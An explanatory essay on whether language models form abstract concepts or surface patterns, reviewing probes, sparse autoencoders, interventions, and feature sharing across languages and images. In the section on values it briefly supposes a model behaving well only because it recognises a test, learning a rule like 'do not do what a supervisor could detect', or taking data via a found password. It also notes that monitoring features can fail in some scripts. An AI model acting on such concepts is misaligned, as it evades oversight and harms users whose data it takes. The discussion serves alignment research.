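# Do language models form abstract concepts or learn surface patterns? The evidence, and what it implies for learned values

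## What would count as an abstract concept, and how researchers test for one

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Models first trained this way now translate, write code, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, but researchers disagree about how they do it. The models might form abstract concepts, or they might learn surface patterns. An abstract concept is something a model represents in the same way across different wordings, languages or media, and uses in its computation. A surface pattern is a regularity tied to particular words, word order, language or format rather than to meaning.

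A model might complete "Stealing is" with "wrong" because it has connected a general idea of theft with a general idea of wrongness. It might also do so because it has seen those three words together many thousands of times, and the output would be the same.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the strongest form of the second reading. It treats a language model as an enormous n-gram model, an older kind of program that counts how often each word follows a given short sequence of words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related position, the strong "stochastic parrot" argument, which holds that models cannot get beyond statistical pattern matching to abstraction or reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz reject the purely deflationary view, but they accept that models memorise passages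 and rely on shallow shortcuts. In their account, crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, and the useful question is which of them performs a given task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on grammar, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. Models appear to reuse some grammatical mechanisms across tasks, but those mechanisms still depend on how frequent the words are. A mixture of abstract concepts and surface patterns is therefore a serious third option, and the answer may differ from one concept to the next.

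### Training, and what it leaves inside the model

Developers train an assistant in two main stages. In pretraining, the model guesses the next token, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to reduce its error. Developers don't supply a definition of a concept such as theft. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Anthropic as saying that this stage turns the model "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant". The assistant is still a text predictor in form, because it produces its replies by completing the assistant's side of a dialogue.

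Beckmann and Queloz use the Golden Gate Bridge to explain why learning to predict words would produce concepts. A text may refer to the bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in any of hundreds of languages, and what comes next depends on its being the same bridge. A model that treats all these phrases as mentions of one thing will therefore predict better. Beckmann and Queloz also note that a model learns a distinction only where it improves prediction. Much of the text that condemns theft presumably contains "steal" or "thief". Where the word alone predicts the condemnation well enough, training does little to push the model toward a more abstract concept of theft.

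A model's internal state is the long list of numbers it computes for each token, which each layer updates. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about the input. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, say from "nothing to do with theft" to "plainly about theft". A feature is a direction that researchers have found to respond to one recognisable property. Researchers look for directions because single units in the network often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, as some representations have a more complicated shape.

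### Reading an internal state, and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal state. To build one for theft, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, some about theft and some not, and records the internal state h for each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the theft sentences and low for the rest. If the score also sorts new sentences correctly, the property is decodable from the internal state.

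A probe can only look for what the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. Standard training penalises both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, so most of the z values fall to zero. The researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. They also describe general features that fail to activate when a more specific one does, such as a "starts with S" feature that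 misses the word "short". Similarly, a "theft" feature could miss embezzlement even though the model represents embezzlement as theft.

Probes and autoencoders only read. An intervention changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes with it. To remove a direction w, the researcher subtracts from h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing the theft direction stops a model's outputs from condemning theft but not lying, the direction probably contributed to the outputs about theft. Other interventions add a direction, or replace part of the model's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another.

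### Information that a probe can read and the model ignores

Even if the theft probe is right 95 times in 100, that does not show that the model uses the probe's direction to judge theft. Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe shows a correlation between an internal state and a property, but does not establish whether the property affects the model's predictions. A layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies theft, such as mentions of the police.

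In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. Probes still identified tense correctly 78 to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting values instead, the probes were right only 60 to 63 percent of the time. These networks are older and simpler than today's models, but the point that a model can hold information its task never required still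 applies.

A standard guard against probes that merely memorise words is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. A large difference shows that the internal state contains the property, but not that the model uses it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied a truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer factual statements falsely. The study ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1 percent for 16 random ones. Removing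 the features that ranked high on both lists did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, so the features affected which word the model chose more than whether its answer was accurate. The experiment covered one model, one layer and a task with two possible answers, but it shows that a good truth probe does not by itself identify what drives the answer.

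A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping parts of the internal state changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but swapping had no effect on the prediction.

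Interventions are better evidence than probes that a model uses a property, but they don't prove it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that the removal methods in earlier work can leave traces of a property behind or damage related properties. If removing a property changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information. A swap may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

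### Five tests, with theft as the example

Since no single measurement settles whether a model has a concept, it helps to separate five tests.

The most direct test is for shared representation, which means checking whether the same internal pattern appears for "stealing", for "taking what belongs to someone else without asking" and for the French "voler". Beckmann and Queloz add that the pattern must be specific. If it responds just as strongly to borrowing, or to crime in general, it does not represent theft. Features shared across languages are the first evidence of this kind.

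Causal use asks whether the pattern does anything. Weakening it should change the model's verdicts on theft and leave its verdicts on cruelty alone.

In a recombination test, researchers check whether a model can combine a concept with others that it was rarely paired with in the training text. For example, they could ask whether it is stealing to take back your own bicycle from a thief, or for an actor to pocket a watch on stage. Familiar phrases would help the model little with either question.

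Access from any direction means that the model can use what it has learned whichever way a question approaches it. If it says that stealing is wrong when asked about stealing, it should also name stealing when asked to list wrongs that involve property. A model that has only learned a sequence of words from left to right might be able to recall it only in that order.

To test for transfer after training, researchers fine-tune a model on some cases and check whether its responses also change on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike the fine-tuning data. For example, developers could fine-tune a model to condemn theft using only examples of shoplifting and burglary, then check whether it becomes more likely to condemn an employer who withholds wages.

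A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in image models. They based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts and used simple drawings that varied in layout, shape and stroke. The models tied their labels to the right visual properties, represented each property consistently across examples, and kept the other properties intact when the researchers removed one. They did not pass the test of causal use, though better tools for removing concepts might change that result.

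A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It can have a shared representation that it doesn't use. A direction in its activations can control its answers in English but have no counterpart in Swahili. A model can represent theft well and still recall a rule about it only when prompted with one end of the rule. Transfer also depends on what the training examples have in common, so a model with an excellent concept of theft could still learn a lesson about shops, rather than about theft, from shoplifting cases.

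Now put the model that says "stealing is wrong" into four situations. The three readings predict different things.

| Situation | General concept | Local patterns | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "She left with a coat that wasn't hers, and knew it" | Condemns it, as with "steal" | Condemns it if the phrasing is common | Condemns it, perhaps less reliably than the familiar wording |
| Translation into a language with little training text | Same verdict, if the model can read the language | Verdict depends on what the text in that language happened to contain | Same verdict in major languages, uneven in small ones |
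| New kind of theft: an employee diverts the firm's computing power to a private business | Condemns it once the facts are clear | No objection unless familiar words appear | Condemns it when it resembles known thefts |
| The model could steal: a password left in a file would unlock data that its user has not paid for | Can recognise the act as theft; its conduct remains open | Nobody has mentioned stealing, so nothing triggers the verdict | Holds back where the task resembles its training |

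A correct answer to an easy paraphrase is weak evidence, because every reading predicts it. Success with the rare language or the new kind of theft is stronger evidence. The last row tests the model's behavior. Even the most generous reading, on which the model has a fully general concept of theft and of its wrongness, does not predict that the model will leave the password alone, since people who know that stealing is wrong sometimes steal.

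### Three claims about a model's values

To say that a model has learned a value can therefore mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model has the concept, meaning that it represents theft and wrongness in general form and connects them. A model needs these representations to write a crime novel, and they would be equally useful for planning a burglary.

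A stronger claim is that the model acts on the concept, even when nobody has asked about it. Good behaviour in tests supports this claim but does not establish it. Barez and colleagues note that two models can compute identical outputs in quite different ways, and that a high alignment score may come from "a shallow policy that breaks under distribution shift". A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Examining the model's internals helps only if the researcher also intervenes on them. The same survey lists judging a model's alignment from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

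The remaining claim is that the model has learned the concept the developers intended. Suppose they wanted "do not take what belongs to others without their consent". The examples they chose may fit "do not break the law" just as well, or "do not do what the user would object to", or "do not do what a supervisor could detect". All of these concepts are abstract, and any of them could hold across languages, drive behaviour and extend to new cases, and so pass all five tests. They call for different behaviour only in particular situations, such as when taking something is legal but plainly without consent, or when no one will ever notice a theft. Evidence that models form general concepts is therefore not necessarily good news about their values. A model that has learned a general but mistaken concept will apply it in every new situation the concept covers, whereas a habit tied to certain words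 fails only in the cases where the words change.

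## Features shared across languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps most of its meaning. "She stole a coat" has no characters in common with its Chinese translation, so if the same internal pattern appears in a model for both sentences, it can't depend on the letters or on familiar English word sequences. Shared meaning is the obvious explanation, but translations also tend to share numerals, punctuation and length, and French has many words that look like their English equivalents. Researchers therefore need a baseline, usually unrelated texts in the same two languages. If unrelated texts share nearly as many features as translations do, the overlap is weak evidence that the features represent meaning.

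### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of sharing through a whole computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, three prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to begin the answer.

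The steps can't be read directly from the model, so the researchers trained a second network, called a replacement model, to approximate Haiku's feed-forward layers, which process each token's state separately. The replacement uses 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the answer, and through which other features. They then dropped the minor contributors and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

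The traced steps were much the same in all three languages. Features for smallness became active on "small", "petit" or "小". At the end of the prompt, other features responded to the request for an opposite, and the two groups together activated features for largeness. Features in the first few layers detected the language of the prompt, partly from the quotation mark, and determined the language of the answer. The features for smallness, opposites and largeness respond to text in many languages, but those for quotation marks and some of those that select the final word are specific to one language.

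The three computations were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to appear in all three diagrams.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. When they replaced the small-size features with heat features, also from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. If Haiku had separate English and French routines for this task, features from the English one should not have worked in the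 French one. However, the synonym swap changed the answer only at about four times the features' normal strength, though that threshold was similar in all three languages.

Language is sometimes hard to separate from the rest of a model's state. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 28 pairs of languages in three open models. Most directions were close to independent, but those for related languages overlapped. Adding a direction to a model's state changed its scores for possible next words but had little control over the text it generated.

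Three prompts about one adjective are a narrow base, so Lindsey and colleagues also ran Haiku on paragraphs about many topics and on their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in at least one)

Overlap is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one, so 40 features out of 100 would give an overlap of 0.4. Features near the model's input and output were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Haiku also shared more than a smaller model did, over twice as much according to Anthropic's summary, and the difference was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French. Two models are too few to establish that sharing increases with model size.

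The overlap score rose with the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from the same Anthropic team, considered two explanations, that stray activations were inflating the score or that the model builds up a fuller representation of a text as it reads. They measured the overlap between the first sentences of English and French paragraphs and compared it with the overlap between the last sentences, which are about equally long. The last sentences overlapped more in translated paragraphs, but the first sentences overlapped more in unrelated ones. Stray activations would have affected first and last sentences alike, so the result favours the second explanation.

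Haiku's features were also shared unevenly across languages. The multilingual features for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages, and answers in those languages relied more on language-specific features near the output. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation in which English is the default output.

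Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention patterns, which move information between tokens, without explaining them. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by redirecting attention, so the method can't explain the central step of the computation. The swaps are good evidence that Haiku uses shared features, but they don't show how it combines them.

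### Grammar

A word like "small" has a close equivalent in most languages. Grammatical categories are a harder test, since languages mark them in different ways or not at all. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for number, gender, tense and similar categories in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each category in each language, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe's output.

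For some categories, up to half of these features were the same from language to language. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different categories overlapped much less, by 14 percent on average. The lists for masculine and singular overlapped by 41 percent, which makes sense because many languages express both in a single ending or pronoun.

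The researchers then removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 64 percent, so the probes relied mostly on a few very general features. But a probe is the researcher's own classifier, and given the earlier experiments on probing, we can't assume that Llama relies on the same features.

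Brinkmann and colleagues addressed this with a translation task in English, French, German and Turkish. While the model translated, they set the features for a grammatical category to unusually high or low values, for example to turn a singular into a plural. They report that this changed the intended category with few side effects on others. This is stronger evidence than the probe result, because changing the features changed what the model wrote.

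Language models can also share procedures across languages. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used test sentences of the form "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2, an English model, had found a circuit (a set of connected parts that together produce the answer) for this task. Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

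Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit for the English and Chinese versions of the task in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. The correlation between how often each head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this English task and an unrelated English one. More surprisingly, GPT-2 and a Chinese-only model of the same design learned very similar circuits despite sharing no training. The circuits differed in some ways. For example, the researchers found one type of head only in the Chinese model.

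A second task involved past-tense verbs, which change form in English but not in Chinese. Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese-English model, used one routine for the part of the task common to both languages and added a step for English. Some attention heads helped to copy the verb in both languages, while others promoted past-tense forms only in English. Switching off the late feed-forward layers cut the share of English prompts on which the model ranked the right verb first from 58 to 18 percent, but the Chinese share stayed at about 25 percent.

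These results cover two tasks in one pair of languages. A model can also do the name task without understanding Susan, Mary or bars, because it only has to find the name that occurs once. The name result shows that models learn procedures that don't depend on particular words. It is less informative about concepts such as theft, where the model has to represent what the words mean.

### How sharing develops in training

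Finding out whether the sharing was there from the start requires looking at a model during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) examined saved copies of BLOOM from different points in its pretraining. After 1,000 steps, a probe could identify the language of a text from any layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57 percent, and the middle layers held less information about the language than the final ones.

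For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they also searched for single units in the network whose activity distinguished sentences containing the concept from other sentences. Late in training, two languages shared, on average, about a sixth of the 500 most selective units for a concept. The sharing was strongest in the middle layers.

Riemenschneider and Frank tested what these units do by setting the "earthquake" units identified from Spanish sentences to their typical values and letting the model write from an empty prompt. At training step 10,000 it wrote about earthquakes mostly in Spanish, but by step 400,000 it did so mostly in English. The units still encoded the concept but apparently no longer encoded the language, so the model defaulted to the most common language in its training data. Setting units identified from Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text,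 so it is unclear how well a model can use a shared concept when writing in a language it handles poorly.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) applies a stricter test to EuroLLM-1.7B, an open model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points in its pretraining. While the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, the researchers replaced its internal state with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French word for "mill", the average must represent the concept without specifying the language, and the part of the model that produces French must be able to use it.

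Körner and colleagues found that a shared concept space of this kind appeared early in pretraining and improved afterwards. Languages with a larger share of the training data generally connected to it better. The early appearance may still be compatible with the initial language-specific phase in BLOOM, because EuroLLM could have gone through such a phase before its earliest saved copy, at step 4,000. Its 4 trillion training tokens were spread over roughly 300,000 steps, so if the steps were of equal size, the model had already processed about 50 billion tokens by that point.

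A manual check of the outputs showed that an intervention can raise a model's translation score by changing its tendencies, without making it a better translator. The French word "coin" means "corner", but the unaltered model tended to copy it into English as "coin". Some of the apparent improvement after a swap came from cases like this, where the model stopped copying and translated instead. In other cases, it chose a different sense of an ambiguous word.

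### Models trained on one language each

A multilingual model might share features across languages for at least two reasons. Its languages compete for the same limited set of weights, and Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that this pressure forces the model to compress separate representations into common ones. Its training data may also contain translations side by side, as EuroLLM's does. The Goldfish models remove both influences because each of these small models is trained on a single language, with its own vocabulary, texts and weights.

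Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, ran translated sentences through Goldfish models for nine languages. They compared the models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that is high when sentences close together in one model's internal space are also close together in the other's. Across 36 pairs of models, the score averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. The score rose with the amount of training data and was higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German, 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic). Five larger models from different research groups gave similar results.

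The score can't show whether the models share concepts. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026), another study of the Goldfish models, raises the possibility that the models may have learned language-specific features that only look aligned in a correlation. To distinguish the two, researchers have to move a state from one model into another and see whether the receiving model can use it.

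Zhou and colleagues first needed a way to convert between the models. Each model starts training from its own random weights, so there is no reason for the same coordinate to mean the same thing in two of them. Using translated sentences, they fitted a single rotation W for each layer so that, with each state written as a row of numbers,

h(English) · W ≈ h(German), where WᵀW = I

The condition on W lets it rotate or reflect the whole space but not stretch it. In the final layer, accuracy at picking the right translation from the test sentences was 89 percent with W and 0.2 percent without it.

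They then tested these rotations on a task they had not used to fit them. They took the English model's state for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model's prompt about the capital of another. This raised the probability the German model gave to the inserted country's capital in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for the German model's own state for that country and about half for random states. Across five target languages, the rotated states succeeded 66 to 85 percent of the time. This score counts any rise in probability, even one too small to change the answer, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the swap as flipping the prediction.

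The two Goldfish studies disagree on whether inserted states need to be converted first. One reports that they steered predictions in the right direction without any conversion. When Zhou and colleagues inserted states without rotating them, the results were below chance, as one would expect if each model has its own arbitrary coordinates.

The rotation experiments are evidence that the similarity between representations in different languages is conceptual rather than just correlational, at least for simple facts in small models. They also weaken the compression explanation. Each Goldfish model learns only one language, so similar representations can arise without competition between languages, though such competition may well increase sharing within one model. The similarity more likely arises because texts in different languages describe the same world.

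### Partial sharing

Even within one model, sharing is a matter of degree. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three grammatical patterns in four models and up to fifteen languages. One was agreement between subject and verb, as in "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are". For each language they learned a direction a, of length one, that controls the choice. Given the state b from the singular sentence and the state s from the plural one, they changed b to

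b′ = b + ((s − b)·a) a

This changes the state only along the one direction. If the direction is right, the model now assigns "are" the higher probability. They then applied the direction they had learned in one language to the same pattern in another.

The directions worked far better across languages than on unrelated words or on the other two grammatical patterns. But they worked best in the language they came from, and transferred less well to languages with less similar grammar. Grammatical similarity explained more of the transfer than language family did. Directions transferred especially well to and from some languages. These tended to be grammatically typical languages rather than those with the most training text, though the comparison rests on 7 to 13 languages per pattern. Whether these models have a single concept of plural is therefore a matter of degree, since Italian and French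 largely share a representation that more distant languages share less.

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison than translation does. It is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to study Google's Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Feature overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.73. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording, still overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

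Individual features were less dependable than those averages suggest. Karne selected features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian and whose labels, written by another language model, named a topic such as "political leaders" or "Olympic athletes". In a late layer, these features failed to respond to 7 percent of English paraphrases and 30 percent of the same sentences in Serbian. They missed Serbian sentences 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic script as in Latin script. The feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

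Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian somewhat. That choice doesn't favour either Serbian script, so it is less likely to explain the difference between Latin and Cyrillic. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. When a specific feature fails, a more general one may take over, in which case the model still represents the meaning. Still, someone monitoring a model with a single feature labelled "deception" could not tell from the label that it might work less well in Serbian.

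### Similar features that can't replace one another

Suppose a model processes a sentence about someone taking a coat, once in English and once in Swahili. Each time, its internal state has a large component for the topic and a small one for whether the owner agreed, which determines whether the act is theft. If the two states match on the topic but differ on consent, their similarity score can still be high because the large component dominates it.

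In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether greater similarity across languages goes along with a shared function. They had five small models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. For each layer, they trained an ordinary autoencoder and a second one, called GI-SAE, with an additional training goal that rewarded similar features for the same problem in any language.

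They then took the features that were active in both of two languages and replaced their strengths in one language with their strengths in the other. If the features have the same function, the model's next-token predictions should barely change. The measure was

disruption per feature = (change after a swap between languages − change after a swap within one language) / number of shared features

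GI-SAE made the features look more alike at nearly every layer. The last column below counts the layers where it also reduced the disruption.

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average rise in similarity score with GI-SAE | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
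| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest rise in similarity, but more than half of its layers showed no benefit. In Gemma, the swaps became more disruptive at every layer. The experiment changed only the autoencoder used to describe the models, so a large part of the added similarity must have come from the autoencoder.

Gemma's results show that high overlap between languages can be misleading. Around 90 percent of its active features were shared between languages, but many of them probably reflect what all the problems have in common. When Bogdanov and Huang swapped values at one representative layer using the ordinary autoencoder, values from a different mathematics problem worked about as well as values from the same problem in another language. In a manual check across the models, the most consistently shared features marked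 things like the end of an answer or the phrase that introduces it, and few belonged to the middle of the reasoning. These features are abstract, since they hold across several languages, but they relate more to the layout of a solution than to its arithmetic. The study covers only small models and one kind of task, and Llama and Phi each solved only about 60 problems in all six languages.

Translation experiments are most informative when they include a swap. Overlap above a baseline shows that something in a model's state stays the same when the language changes, while a successful swap, like the ones in Haiku, shows that the model can use the same part in more than one language. Neither result rules out a general but mistaken concept, which would work across languages just as well as the intended one.

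## Concepts shared between text and images

A feature that responds to both a photograph of a bridge and the word "bridge" is unlikely to depend on surface form. The photograph and the word have less in common on the surface than an English sentence and its Chinese translation, because both sentences reach a model as tokens, while the photograph starts out as a grid of colours.

Researchers have asked whether a single model that handles text and images uses the same feature for a word and for a picture of the thing it names. They have also asked whether a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images organise concepts in the same way. Finding shared features in a single model would not imply that separately trained models organise concepts alike, because captioned images can teach a single model to connect words and pictures directly.

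### One feature for a word and a picture

In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that respond to photographs, sketches and the written name of one person, such as the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the word "spider". The word was shown as an image, so the unit linked pictures to images of writing, not to text tokens.

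The connection between text and images affected how CLIP classified pictures. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance unit that responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that unit, and handwritten text in ordinary photographs could often make it misclassify them too. CLIP's concept was abstract, but it conflated a thing with its written label. Another unit linked the Middle East with terrorism, an equally abstract association that CLIP's developers plainly did not want.

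Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features that respond to both text and images in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the model's middle layer. They used only text for this training, but many of the features also responded to images, so the link between word and picture must already have existed in Sonnet's internal state. One feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in photographs and in the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles in several other languages.

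When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet started describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but the steering examples are text conversations. The evidence from images is a set of images that activate the feature, and they found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to everything it should.

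A more recent experiment combines recognition with intervention, although its pictures are made of text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a preliminary note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) gave Claude models faces drawn with keyboard characters and faces written in SVG, a code that describes shapes. A single feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to prose about eyes in several languages. An "@" activated the feature only when it came after lines that looked like the top of a head.

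The researchers had used ordinary sentences to find a feature that promotes the word "smile". They then suppressed that feature while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was drawing a face, and the model drew a frown. When they suppressed it half as strongly, the model drew a straight mouth. This is good evidence that the model uses the same concept in text and images.

The same features also depended on the order of the code. In one hand-drawn dog, no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the line for the nose below the lines for the eyes. In another drawing, after they moved the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Reordering lines of code often leaves the picture looking the same, so here a surface pattern affects when the model applies an abstract concept.

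*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared how three open models do the same task with real images and with text. For example, a model had to count the bananas in a photograph or in a list of words. The researchers identified the circuit for each version and divided it into the parts that process the image or list, the question, and the final answer. On average, the two circuits shared only 18 percent of their components. The parts that process the question overlapped by just 12 percent, although the question was nearly identical.

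But when the researchers swapped the question parts between the two circuits, the circuits still worked about as well, and the same was true of the answer parts, so different components were doing the same job. Swapping the parts that process the image or list made the circuits work much worse. The internal states for images came to resemble those for the equivalent text only in later layers, apparently too late for the rest of the computation to make full use of them. Copying the image states from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between image and text tasks.

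These models connect words with pictures, but the connection is uneven and forms late. Components that barely overlap can replace one another, whereas in the translation experiments, features that looked alike could fail when swapped. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), similarly warns that text and image features with the same label may have different directions or causal roles.

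### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Captioned images could explain all the connections described so far, but not a resemblance between a text model and an image model trained separately. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that such models are growing more alike as they improve, and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares text and images to the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of the world.

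The paper gives three reasons why models might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for one, so broad training leaves models less room to differ. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, neural networks tend toward simple solutions, which should narrow the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each medium records every event in its own way, with exactly one record per event. A model learns to distinguish records that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, it gives records a and b internal states f(a) and f(b) such that

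f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, and P(a) P(b) is the probability if they were unrelated. If umbrellas appear near rain five times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 5. Each event has one word and one image, so the probabilities are the same for words and images, and the text model and the image model end up with the same pattern of similarities.

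Real captions and photographs don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking how words could convey a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models' representations will match only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information.

To measure agreement, they used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. It requires a gallery of n images with captions. The image model processes the images and the language model processes the captions. For each item, the researcher finds the k closest images in the image model's internal space and the k closest captions in the language model's, then counts how many items are on both lists:

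score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

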